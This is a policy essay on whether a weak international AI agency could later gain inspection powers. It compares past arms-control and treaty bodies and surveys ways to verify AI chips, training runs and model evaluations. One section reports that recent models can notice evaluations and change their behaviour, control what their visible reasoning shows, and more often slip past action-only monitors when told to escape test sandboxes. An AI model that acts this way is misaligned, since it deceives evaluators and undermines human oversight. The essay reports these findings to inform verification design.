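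Negotiators took about twenty years longer to finish the chemical weapons treaty. It opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in April 1997, and it had a strong verification body from the start, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members had to declare their stocks and factories and admit inspectors. By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Its founders could also learn from the older IAEA, which was the model for much of the OPCW's design, according to Wasil and colleagues.

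On paper, the OPCW's strongest power is the challenge inspection. Any member can demand a search of any site in another member's territory, and the host cannot refuse. Its Executive Council can stop the search only if three-quarters of the council's members vote against it within 12 hours. The inspectors may then arrive with as little as 12 hours' warning.

No OPCW member has ever requested a challenge inspection, a short-notice search of another member's territory. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to test samples taken in England but did not demand a search in Russia. Governments have several reasons to hold back. They might have to reveal how they got their information, and a search that found nothing would embarrass them and help the accused. The accused could also respond by requesting a search of its own. The possibility of a search may have deterred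 some cheating, but nobody can measure that. MIRI's draft AI treaty relies on similar short-notice visits, so its members might not request them either, even if the two founding members never used their vetoes.

The OPCW did gain one important power later. In 2017, Russia used its veto to end a UN investigation into who was using chemical weapons in Syria. In response, the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 in June 2018 to let its own staff name those responsible. The members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021. But Russia blocked stricter measures in the Security Council (Wasil, 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*). When the United States accused Russian forces of using chemical weapons in Ukraine in 2024, no official OPCW investigation followed.

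The comparison favours a strong start, but less clearly than it first appears. The biological treaty was in force 22 years before the chemical one, and many governments stopped working on biological weapons. Chemical weapons are easier to check, because a military stockpile weighs thousands of tonnes, whereas a small laboratory can grow a dangerous germ from a single sample. The chemical treaty also benefited from the end of the Cold War. If negotiators had insisted on inspectors in 1972, there might have been no biological treaty.

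### Sensors that work and inspections that can't start

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for strong verification, but it cannot come into force until all 44 countries on a list ratify it. Nine ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified the treaty. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

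Governments began building the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty before the treaty took effect. A preparatory organisation in Vienna started work within months of the treaty opening for signature, and about 300 of the 337 planned stations and laboratories now operate. The stations detect shock waves in the ground, sea and air and sample the air for radioactive particles. They picked up all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017. Yet the organisation cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty takes effect, and any one of several governments can prevent that by not ratifying it.

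This is useful evidence that technical work can advance well ahead of political agreement, but not that inspections will follow, since they have remained about as distant for thirty years.

An older test agreement had a better outcome. The 1974 treaty that capped the size of American and Soviet underground nuclear tests provided no on-site inspections, and neither country ratified it for years. In 1988 scientists from each side measured an explosion at the other's test site. Two years later the governments signed a protocol that allowed inspectors at larger tests, and the treaty came into force. Adding inspections took 16 years. It required a Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who had decided that he wanted arms control, and the agreement of only two countries.

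Inspections between rivals can also end. Wasil and colleagues write that the first START treaty let American and Russian inspectors keep a permanent watch outside some of each other's missile factories. Its successor, New START, relied on periodic visits, which Russia halted in August 2022.

### What happens to organisations in general

Seven cases are too few to estimate how often weak bodies grow stronger, so political scientists have scored the founding documents and later rules of larger samples of such bodies.

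*From Scoring to Aggregation* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017) covers 76 international organisations between 1950 and 2010 and measures two kinds of authority on scales from 0 to 1. Delegation is the authority governments hand over to people who do not take their orders, such as permanent staff, judges or elected parliamentarians. Pooling is the authority governments exercise together under rules that give no single government a veto. An organisation scores higher on pooling if its members vote by majority and the results bind them without separate ratification.

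| Change between 1950 and 2010 | Delegation | Pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | 44 organisations | 37 |
| Fell | 5 | 12 |
| Stayed the same | 27 | 27 |

Delegation rose in 58 per cent of the organisations and fell in very few, which gives some support to starting weak, but the average rise was small. Among the 51 organisations that existed throughout 1975 to 2010, average delegation went from 0.16 to 0.24. Hooghe and colleagues compare this to replacing temporary arbitrators with a standing court that private parties can use. Most of the rise came after 1992, so it may be due in large part to the unusually cooperative years after the Cold War.

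They also find almost no link between how much delegation an organisation typically had and how much it changed. This fits neither side's view well. If early cooperation built momentum, organisations with more authority should have changed more, and if weakness were a trap, those with little authority should have stayed weak. By contrast, organisations with a lot of pooling mostly had it from the start. This matters because the IAEA and ICAO both widened their checks without giving every member a veto.

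These scores hardly measure inspection. They cover how an organisation admits and expels members, changes its charter, sets its budget, deals with members who don't pay, and makes policy. For example, Hooghe and colleagues rate ICAO's delegation as moderate and stable, even though the period includes 1999, when ICAO began auditing every member. An organisation could also gain a court and a parliament without gaining the power to inspect factories.

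Zürn, Tokhi and Binder (2021), in *The International Authority Database*, get closer to the question because they score monitoring separately. They follow 34 organisations from as early as 1920 until 2013, and they combine two scores:

*monitoring authority = √(autonomy × bindingness)*

Autonomy is high when independent staff do the monitoring and individual members don't control it. Bindingness is high when the staff can use intrusive methods such as on-site inspections, and low when they can only collect what governments choose to report. The formula multiplies the two, so a body with independent staff but no means of checking anything scores zero.

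The average for monitoring, across all organisations and years, is 0.14, lower than for making rules (0.32), settling disputes about them (0.37) and even enforcement (0.17). Zürn and colleagues were somewhat surprised that governments seemed more reluctant to be monitored than punished. Monitoring authority also grew only weakly over the period, while the power to set agendas, make rules and interpret them grew considerably.

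This is the most relevant statistic available, and it is evidence against the idea that organisations tend to gain inspection powers as they mature. However, the sample does not include the IAEA or the OPCW. Its three security organisations, including NATO, all rank in the lowest quarter for overall authority, but none exists mainly to check on its own members. The average also obscures the few organisations with very strong monitoring, at least one of which reached the maximum score.

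### Zombies and deaths

A modest agency also has to stay active long enough to grow. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 organisations that promote trade among their members, from 1948 to 2013. Gray counted an organisation as alive in a given year if it held at least one meeting and its members traded at least as much as their wealth, distance and shared history would predict. An organisation that met but whose members traded less than that was a zombie, and one that was inactive or had vanished from the standard yearbook was dead.

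About 52 per cent of the organisations were alive, 38 per cent were zombies and 10 per cent were dead. Some moved between categories. The Arab Maghreb Union stopped holding summits in 1994 but became active again after the Arab Spring. The West African group ECOWAS made little progress on trade but became an important peacekeeper. Gray's basic measure does not capture that shift, but a later policy brief by Gray treats this kind of change as separate from stagnation.

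Organisations did better when their staff had real independence and their headquarters was in a city where skilled people wanted to live. The Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM put its headquarters in Georgetown, Guyana, when the country was fairly prosperous, and later struggled to recruit senior staff as crime rose and the economy declined. But success could easily lead to independence as well as result from it, since governments may give more freedom to staff who are doing well. Gray also found some evidence that organisations with more ambitious plans for economic integration were more likely to die, which is a reason for caution about starting with strong powers.

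Trade is a rough way to judge an organisation, and we can't assume that 38 per cent of AI agencies would become zombies. But the result makes the entrenchment argument more plausible. An agency can keep its offices and hold meetings for decades without getting any closer to its founders' goals.

Of 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 had ceased to exist by 2015. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, less than half the time ICAO took to gain its audit powers. Technical organisations and those with worldwide membership survived better than most, so a global AI agency that began with testing and standards would have a reasonable chance of surviving. Security organisations may be less likely to survive, although that finding depends on whether an organisation that was replaced counts as having survived. Major organisations are also safer. *The Death of Major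 International Organizations* identifies only 21 that have died since 1815.

### Starting small is different from starting weak

*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) asks how a group of states can become large without settling for shallow cooperation. It recommends beginning with the states that want the most cooperation and admitting others in order of enthusiasm. This well-known theory can be mistaken for advice to start modestly.

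Suppose five governments would accept inspections up to levels 9, 8, 7, 3 and 1 on a scale of ten. If all five write the rules together and each has a veto, they will agree on level 1. If the three most willing start alone, they can agree on level 7. The other two may join later, if membership becomes more valuable or their views change, but they cannot lower the level without the founders' consent. The order of joining changes the result even if the governments start with the same preferences.

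Downs and colleagues expect large groups that began small to end up cooperating more deeply than groups that began large, and they compared this theory with the history of the European Union and twenty environmental agreements. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) fits the pattern fairly well. The evidence is less direct for inspection, because environmental agreements rarely involve it. The original members of a successful group may also have been unusually cooperative for other reasons.

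The theory also assumes that all members have to accept the same level of obligation. If obligations can differ, keen governments can go further without excluding the rest. The Montreal Protocol did this by giving developing countries an extra ten years to meet its first limits.

For an AI agency, this supports starting with a few governments that agree to inspect each other. It does not support starting with a large agency that only shares information, in the hope of adding inspections later. Chesterman and Hall's coalition would be small enough, but its members would not inspect each other. Even if they did, the governments keenest on inspection may not be the ones with the largest data centres. Inspections among three countries that did not include the United States or China would reveal little about American and Chinese companies.

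### The cases people remember

Advocates on both sides cite famous organisations, which are not typical. Suppose governments create 100 bodies without inspectors, and 10 eventually gain the power to inspect. Someone compiling a list thirty years later remembers all 10, because they became important, but only 5 of the other 90. Two-thirds of the bodies on that list gained the power to inspect, although the true rate is one in ten.

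The statistical work reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Zürn and colleagues chose their sample from 174 organisations that were still active in 2012, which excluded any that had died without a successor. If weak organisations are more likely to disappear, the sample will make growth look more common than it was. Failures can be memorable too. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, is well known largely because it has no inspectors.

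Governments tend to leave out inspectors when inspection is technically difficult or a powerful country objects, and those conditions often last. A body may then stay weak for the same reasons that it started weak. In that case, a bolder charter might have left the agency with no members instead of making it stronger. So even if the record shows that weak bodies often stay weak, it is hard to tell from it whether starting weak is the cause.

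### Is there a base rate?

Nobody appears to have taken a full list of organisations founded without inspection powers and counted how many later gained them, so any precise percentage would be invented. Delegation rose in 58 per cent of organisations, but that figure doesn't measure how many gained inspection powers. Nor is it an upper limit, because ICAO gained the power to audit without any change in its delegation score.

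Five of the seven bodies and treaties in the table began with no checks. Three of them (ICAO, IMO and FATF) later gained regular visits, though two took more than fifty years to do so. All three mainly examine whether a government is doing its job properly. The other two still have no compulsory inspections after four or five decades. If a modest AI agency needed only to audit national regulators, its supporters could reasonably hope it would gain that power, and quickly if its members controlled something that others badly wanted.

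A weak body is much less likely to gain the power to search for a secret project that a government considers vital to its security. None of the five bodies that began without checks gained that power. The United States and the Soviet Union did accept inspectors at their test sites after 16 years, so rivals can agree to inspections, but this took a change of policy in Moscow rather than the gradual growth of an agency. Given this record and the low, slow-growing scores for monitoring, it would be unwise to plan on a modest AI agency gaining strong inspection powers within ten or fifteen years. The chance is probably well below 50%, though the evidence is too thin for a more precise estimate.

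## Whether AI verification can be ready in time

Whether an AI agency can grow slowly depends on how soon AI becomes too capable for a partly built agency to deal with, and how soon somebody develops working methods for checking AI commitments. Nobody can predict either date precisely, but developing the methods will probably take much less than the fifteen years the IAEA took.

### An agency at the IAEA's pace

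If governments founded an AI agency in 2027 and it developed at the same pace as the IAEA, it would reach each milestone seventy years after the IAEA did.

| Stage | IAEA | AI agency at the same pace |
|---|---|---|
| First general rules, for small facilities only | 1961 | 2031 |
| Comprehensive system on paper | 1972 | 2042 |
| Agreements in effect with the main industrial members | 1977 | 2047 |
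| Broad tools for finding secret activity | 1997 | 2067 |

In the usual version of the comparison, the agency would gain its full powers in 2042. Whether that is soon enough depends almost entirely on which forecast one believes.

Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reports that Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent, and provisionally at 65 per cent. Minimal AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly a system that can do the mental work people typically can. If Legg is right, the agency would be less than a year old when such a system arrived, and would not gain its full powers until about fourteen years later.

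*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports much later dates. Its panel estimated when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens before 2100. The median estimate was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have strong records of accurate prediction. By those estimates, the agency would be ready five to eight years before AI reached that level.

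The two milestones are very different, so both forecasts could be right. AI might match a typical person in 2027 and still need twenty years to outperform the best experts at every task, from surgeons' diagnoses to barristers' arguments. Neither milestone marks when AI becomes dangerous. A model could help someone design a pathogen or break into a power grid while still being mediocre at accounting.

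Even the later forecasts leave less time than they seem to. The superforecasters' median year is 2047, so about half of them must have given earlier dates. In 2042, the system would exist only on paper. If the agency then took as long as the IAEA did to bring in its most important industrial members, it would reach them in 2047, the same year as the median forecast. On the same timeline, it would get broad tools for finding secret projects twenty years later.

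The panel answered in April and May 2026, and AI has moved quickly since. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve every environment in it and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard version, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The evaluation group METR found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the errors OpenAI's base models make when predicting unseen text have shrunk about seven times faster since early 2026 than they did from 2022 through 2025.

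Test scores can rise much faster than usefulness in a job, so these figures don't refute a forecast of 2047. But they make it hard to justify a plan that works only if the later forecasts are right. An agency that had to be ready by 2032 would need to develop three times as fast as the IAEA did.

### What inspectors would have to establish

The second clock depends on what the agency is trying to check. The fullest survey is Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which covers work on thousands of AI chips over several months. To be confident that a country is keeping its promises about such work, inspectors would have to establish that:

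- the work the country declared really happened as described
- that work complied with the rules
- the known data centres did no other large-scale work
- the country had no large data centres or collections of chips that it kept hidden.

A gap in one part of a verification system can undo success in the rest. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of cheating at declared sites but find only 30 per cent of hidden sites, a rational cheater would build a hidden site, and the system's real detection rate would be about 30 per cent.

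Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification that could each, in principle, cover all four points. Three depend on equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three depend on people, through whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. Whistleblower programmes could start now. The equipment needs much more research, and until that is done a determined state could probably get round it.

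Baker and colleagues give no dates for that work. The best source for dates is *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), which supplies most of the estimates below.

| What inspectors check | Method | Estimated development time |
|---|---|---|
| Chip locations | Register of owners and sites, with physical counts | Under 1 year |
| Chip locations | Continuous monitoring of entrances and exits | Under 2 years |
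| Chip locations | Chips that prove roughly where they are | 2–4 years |
| Training runs | Limits on data passing between groups of chips | Short; needs minor changes to existing equipment |
| Training runs | Sealed monitoring device beside each chip | 1–2 years, plus about a year to make and fit |
| Training runs | Equally secure monitoring inside new chips | 3–5 years |
| Training runs | Power meters outside the operator's control | No estimate; early tests only |
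| Model evaluations | Tests inside protected hardware | Simple versions soon; no date for reliable ones |
| Company records | Whistleblower programmes | Ready now |
| Company records | Public database of open sources | Probably within a year |

These are development times, counted from when someone funds the work. They also assume that governments badly want an agreement. Scher and Thiergart caution that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of research first, and secure hardware projects often run late.

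### Finding the chips

The simplest way to locate AI chips is to make owners declare them in a register and then send inspectors to check. Inspectors would visit a data centre, compare a random sample of serial numbers with the register, and install cameras to make sure nobody carried chips out. This needs no new technology, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive buildings.

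A less intrusive method would have the chips prove their location. Servers at known places send a signal, and the chip signs its reply with a secret digital key. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within ten milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow down the area. But if somebody extracts the key, a different chip can reply from a permitted location while the original is used elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart think a leading state could probably extract the key from existing chips.

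New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and that only three companies make the fast memory AI chips need. Inspectors at these companies' factories could record nearly every new chip before it was sold.

But companies have already sold millions of chips without any such record. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners combined. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't show where they are, and Epoch had identified sites housing only 15 per cent of the total, though it was looking only for large sites.

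Satellites can help detect large sites, mainly by spotting their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this detection reliable for sites above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, and doubtful for smaller ones. The 3.4 million chips with smaller or unknown owners could fill more than 300 sites of about that size. Most of these chips are presumably in ordinary commercial data centres, but an agency would have to confirm that.

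Delay harms chip registration more than any other part of verification, because each year without a register adds to the stock of chips that inspectors must later find.

### Recognising a training run

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. One approach resembles the IAEA's bookkeeping. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. The operator declares how it used them, and the agency reruns random samples of the declared work to check whether the results match. If the verified jobs account for 6.8 million chip-hours, 400,000 are unaccounted for.

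Whether that matters depends on the rule. On H100s running at full speed, 400,000 chip-hours allow roughly 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. That is only 1 per cent of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in the American order that President Trump revoked, but MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs outright starting at about that size. A strict rule therefore needs far more exact accounting of chip use than a lenient one.

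Rerunning the work also means handing over code and data that companies and governments guard closely. Both sides would need to trust the computers that did the checking. Scher and Thiergart call this a tall order, and no such shared facility exists.

Power meters could avoid some of these problems because they sit outside the chips and reveal no code. During training, thousands of chips typically calculate together, pause to exchange results, and start again about once a second, so power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Power use has no such steady rhythm when a data centre is answering users' questions.

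Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested the idea on a single Nvidia H200 chip. They clamped a probe around its power cables and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished between training models, running finished models and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models absent from its training data. They then tried four ways of disguising training. All four slowed it down, and an improved detector still caught most attempts.

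A practical meter at a data centre would measure the whole building's power supply rather than one chip's, and would take readings far less often. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated this setting. When the operator did not try to hide training, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of data at only two readings a second, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases.

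They also simulated eight methods of concealment, and only one defeated the detector in most five-minute periods. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87 per cent of the runs that used this method. In small training experiments, the method also required roughly two to four times as much computing to reach the same result.

The result is promising, but nobody has yet repeated it in a working data centre. Other jobs with a similar rhythm can set off the alarm, and the test might miss training that doesn't synchronise the chips. Even the stricter one-day test gives a false alarm at an honest data centre one day in a thousand. An agency that watched 100 such data centres for a year would get about 36 false alarms, and would need a quick way to resolve them without accusing anyone.

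Recognising training is also easier than measuring how much computing took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much computing can be hidden, but the limit is much tighter if inspectors can also rerun the declared work.

A cruder method might be ready sooner. Training a large model on many chips usually requires the chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while sending text to users requires very little. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it. The groups could then serve text to users but could not efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think this may be one of the most effective options if governments need verification soon. However, it would hinder legitimate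 work with images and video, and a new training method that exchanged less data could defeat it.

In the longer run, a small secure computer could sit beside each AI chip in a sealed box and record or restrict the chip's work. The box could be designed to destroy the chip if anyone opened it. Fitting boxes to existing chips would be quicker and much cheaper than designing equally secure new chips and replacing the old ones. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

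### Testing a model that may notice the test

Counting chips and calculations shows how much computing a developer used, but not what the resulting model can do. To find that out, inspectors have to test the model. This is difficult because the developer doesn't want to hand over a valuable model, and the inspectors need proof that they are testing the one in use and not a less capable copy.

Some AI chips already have a feature that runs approved software on encrypted data without revealing either side's secrets to the other. The UK AI Security Institute used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology non-profit. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions could resist a capable state.

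A secure test is still only as good as its questions, and progress in AI can make testing less reliable. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour, and that full access to a model's weights and training logs doesn't solve the problem. An inspector with every document and full access rights might therefore still get a misleading result.

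Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives overseers a chance to notice bad intentions. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that the leading models increasingly solve hard problems without written reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed test environments), recent models got past a monitor that could see only their actions more often than earlier ones did. The institute says that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

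Counting chips and measuring power use don't get harder as AI models become more capable, but evaluating the models does. An agency that began with model evaluations, as Belfield's plan does, would therefore be building its expertise in an area where the work is getting harder. It would have to keep improving its tests just to know as much about next year's models as it knows about this year's.

### Company records and the people who keep them

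The IAEA also learns much from paperwork and public information. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reviews 24 of the agency's tools and examines three in detail.

Krawec rates a public database as highly feasible. The IAEA has an internal system that twice a day collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts, and analysts check the results. Independent researchers could build something similar for AI without permission from any government or company. It would not catch a careful cheat, but it could reveal odd purchases or an undeclared data centre.

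Voluntary reports by companies get a medium rating. Developers already publish "system cards" that describe a new model's abilities and risks, and they could add their use of computing power or the results of outside audits. But a company can leave out whatever it likes.

The third tool is a confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre, modelled on the lists of nuclear material that operators give to the IAEA. Krawec gives it a low rating, although Scher and Thiergart estimate that a chip register would take less than a year. Their estimate reflects technical difficulty, while Krawec's rating also takes institutions into account. The method is ready, but no international body currently has the power to demand the lists.

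Inspectors could also learn about a banned project from its staff. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, excluding people at Microsoft, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A project involving that many people would be hard to keep secret, particularly if inspectors met them regularly and paid rewards for information. A government could respond by using a small, carefully watched team, which is becoming easier as AI models take over programming and research.

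AI could help inspectors as well. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors could examine secret code, report only whether it broke the rules, and then have their memories wiped, so they wouldn't retain the code as a human inspector might. Both sides would first have to trust the auditor, and the UK institute's findings are a reason for caution.

### Why a compute threshold wears out

Many proposals use a compute threshold to decide which training runs need checking. This works only while the amount of computing is a reasonable guide to what a model can do, and better algorithms steadily weaken the connection:

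*computing needed for a fixed ability = computing needed at the start ÷ (yearly efficiency gain)<sup>years</sup>*

Suppose a model just dangerous enough to need inspection takes 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train in 2027, and the agency sets its threshold there. In the table, the computing needed to train such a model falls each year either to a third, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, or more slowly, to half. The table also shows how long the training would take on sixteen H100s running at full speed, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave undeclared.

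| Year | Calculations, falling to a third each year | Time on sixteen H100s | Calculations, halving each year | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 190 years | 10<sup>26</sup> | 190 years |
| 2030 | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 7 years | 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 24 years |
| 2032 | 4.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 9 months | 3.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 6 years |
| 2037 | 1.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 1 day | 9.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 10 weeks |
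| 2042 | 7.0 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 7 minutes | 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 2 days |

The last rows are only illustrative, because such trends rarely continue for fifteen years. But even at the slower rate, a developer in 2032 could train the same model with 1/32 of the computing, and the original threshold would miss it. The table also assumes that a cheating developer still uses H100s, and faster chips would make the problem worse.

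If the agency lowered its threshold every year, it would have to watch more and more developers, including universities and small companies, and its methods would begin to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten compare monitoring known sites, tracking new chips, and finding hidden sites. They conclude that finding hidden sites would fail first, because small sites look like ordinary buildings and there are so many buildings to search. Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large run.

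Counting the calculations in the main training run misses some risks, because developers can make a finished model more capable by training it further or letting it work on a problem for longer.

Baker and colleagues accept that no agency could permanently stop a dangerous AI ability from spreading. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models, so that governments can understand each new dangerous ability and prepare defences before it is widely available. This aim is more modest than stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but more urgent, because a warning is useful only while the danger is new.

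### What follows from immature tools

The case for a modest start is somewhat stronger if the best sensors and secure chips don't exist yet, because an agency with full powers would have little to enforce, and governments would lose little by founding one without those powers. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) adds historical support, showing that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. The IAEA's system developed this way, and the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's medium-range missiles before their long-range ones.

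The opposite conclusion is that governments should quickly fund better tools. Baker and colleagues found that, as of early 2025, most of the unsolved problems they listed were receiving little or no work. In 2024, funders granted $4.1 million for research on one important family of monitoring devices, about the price of 140 H100 chips. An industry that spends billions on a single data centre could easily afford more, so some of the delay is avoidable.

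The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (September 2026) calls for Australia to set up a national research programme on AI verification and run trials in working data centres. Australia has 160 data centres and another 90 in development, so engineers could design monitoring equipment into some of the new ones from the start. The country's AI Safety Institute has no explicit mandate for verification, and the office that verifies nuclear and chemical commitments doesn't cover AI.

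Money can't remove all the delay. Engineers have to build a device before skilled attackers can try to break it, then fix the flaws the attackers find. Rival governments also have to convince themselves that the other side hasn't hidden anything in the design. Still, the estimates run from a few months to about five years, well short of fifteen. Disagreement among its members slowed the IAEA's growth more than missing instruments did, and the same might be true of an AI agency.

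Immature tools therefore justify introducing methods in stages, but not founding an agency without inspectors. The methods closest to ready, such as counting chips, watching exits and interviewing staff, need the most physical access. Methods that would let a government keep inspectors at a distance, such as chips that securely report their own location, are still years away. Scher and Thiergart point out that access can often substitute for technology. An agency with neither could do little more than read what companies chose to publish. Baker recommends combining early research with a limited system that already has the authority to close its gaps quickly. However, governments are most likely to refuse the kind of access that inspectors could use soonest.

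## What governments would accept in 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on advanced AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. This is the firmest agreement the two governments have reached on the subject, and it involves no verification. Bolder proposals that year came from the UN Secretary-General, smaller powers and the heads of AI companies, none of whom can bind either government.

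### A panel, a meeting and a network

The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who write an annual report on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and civil society groups together once a year. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) calls them "mostly powerless". Neither body can enforce anything or covers military AI, so the gaps that critics of a modest start worry about already exist.

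The Global Dialogue meets for two days a year so that people can compare practices and discuss the panel's reports (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). It doesn't even negotiate, and the UN gave it no new money from the regular budget, so it depends on voluntary contributions. Geneva hosted the first session in July 2026, the second is due in May 2027, and a review of both bodies will follow in 2028.

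Camelli and de Mooij want the Dialogue to lead to a "roadmap" that governments could negotiate, with one annex on how to test frontier models and another comparing options for longer-term institutions: a council, a mechanism linking existing agencies, or an observatory. None of these is an inspectorate, even though the plan is meant to make the UN process more ambitious.

The United States objects to some of what already exists. It let the 2025 resolution pass by consensus, but in February 2026 it was one of two countries to vote against appointing the panel's members. That is a bad sign for starting with a weak agency, which is meant to require so little of governments that they have no reason to refuse.

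The network of national AI institutes has more technical skill than the UN bodies but no more power. Nine countries and the European Union launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The founders included the United States and Britain but not China. The members agreed to cooperate on research, testing, guidance and helping other countries take part, and they have since run several joint tests. The network cannot make a company hand over a model. Each institute relies on the access it has at home, which companies in the United States and Britain mostly give voluntarily.

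In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network gained no new powers, so it is hard to call the change growth. It wasn't clearly a drift from its purpose either, because the institutes were already mostly measuring and evaluating models. The British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their own names earlier that year, and the network's new name probably made it easier for the United States to stay.

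But the new name fits Belfield's plan less well than the old one did. Belfield expects the institutes' tests to become standards that a secretariat can monitor. Someone eventually has to decide which test results should stop a company from releasing a model, but a network devoted to measurement can keep improving its tests for years without taking up that question.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

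Earlier talks between the United States and China went badly. The Biden administration brought technical experts to Geneva in 2024 to discuss extreme risks with Chinese officials. China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

The Trump administration tried again in May 2026, when Trump visited Xi Jinping in Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. China's foreign ministry confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue" (Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). The first round took place in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents.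 His proposal did not cover chip export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

By 26 September, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments had each published what they had agreed on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical. They establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. The main difference is that the White House text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

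The agreement is limited. Bessent said in November that the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep humans in charge of them, as EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports. The talks include no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

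An incident channel also depends on the country with the problem choosing to report it. The other country gains no right to check the report or look for unreported incidents. This is a weaker arrangement than the Montreal Protocol, whose members never accepted compulsory inspections but must send regular figures to a secretariat.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said the next day that they had agreed to "some joint guardrails". Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If so, this goes further than the understanding Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the evidence for this agreement is weaker than for the September one, because it comes mostly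 from the American side. jacquesthibs (2026) points out in *Trump on superintelligence* that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

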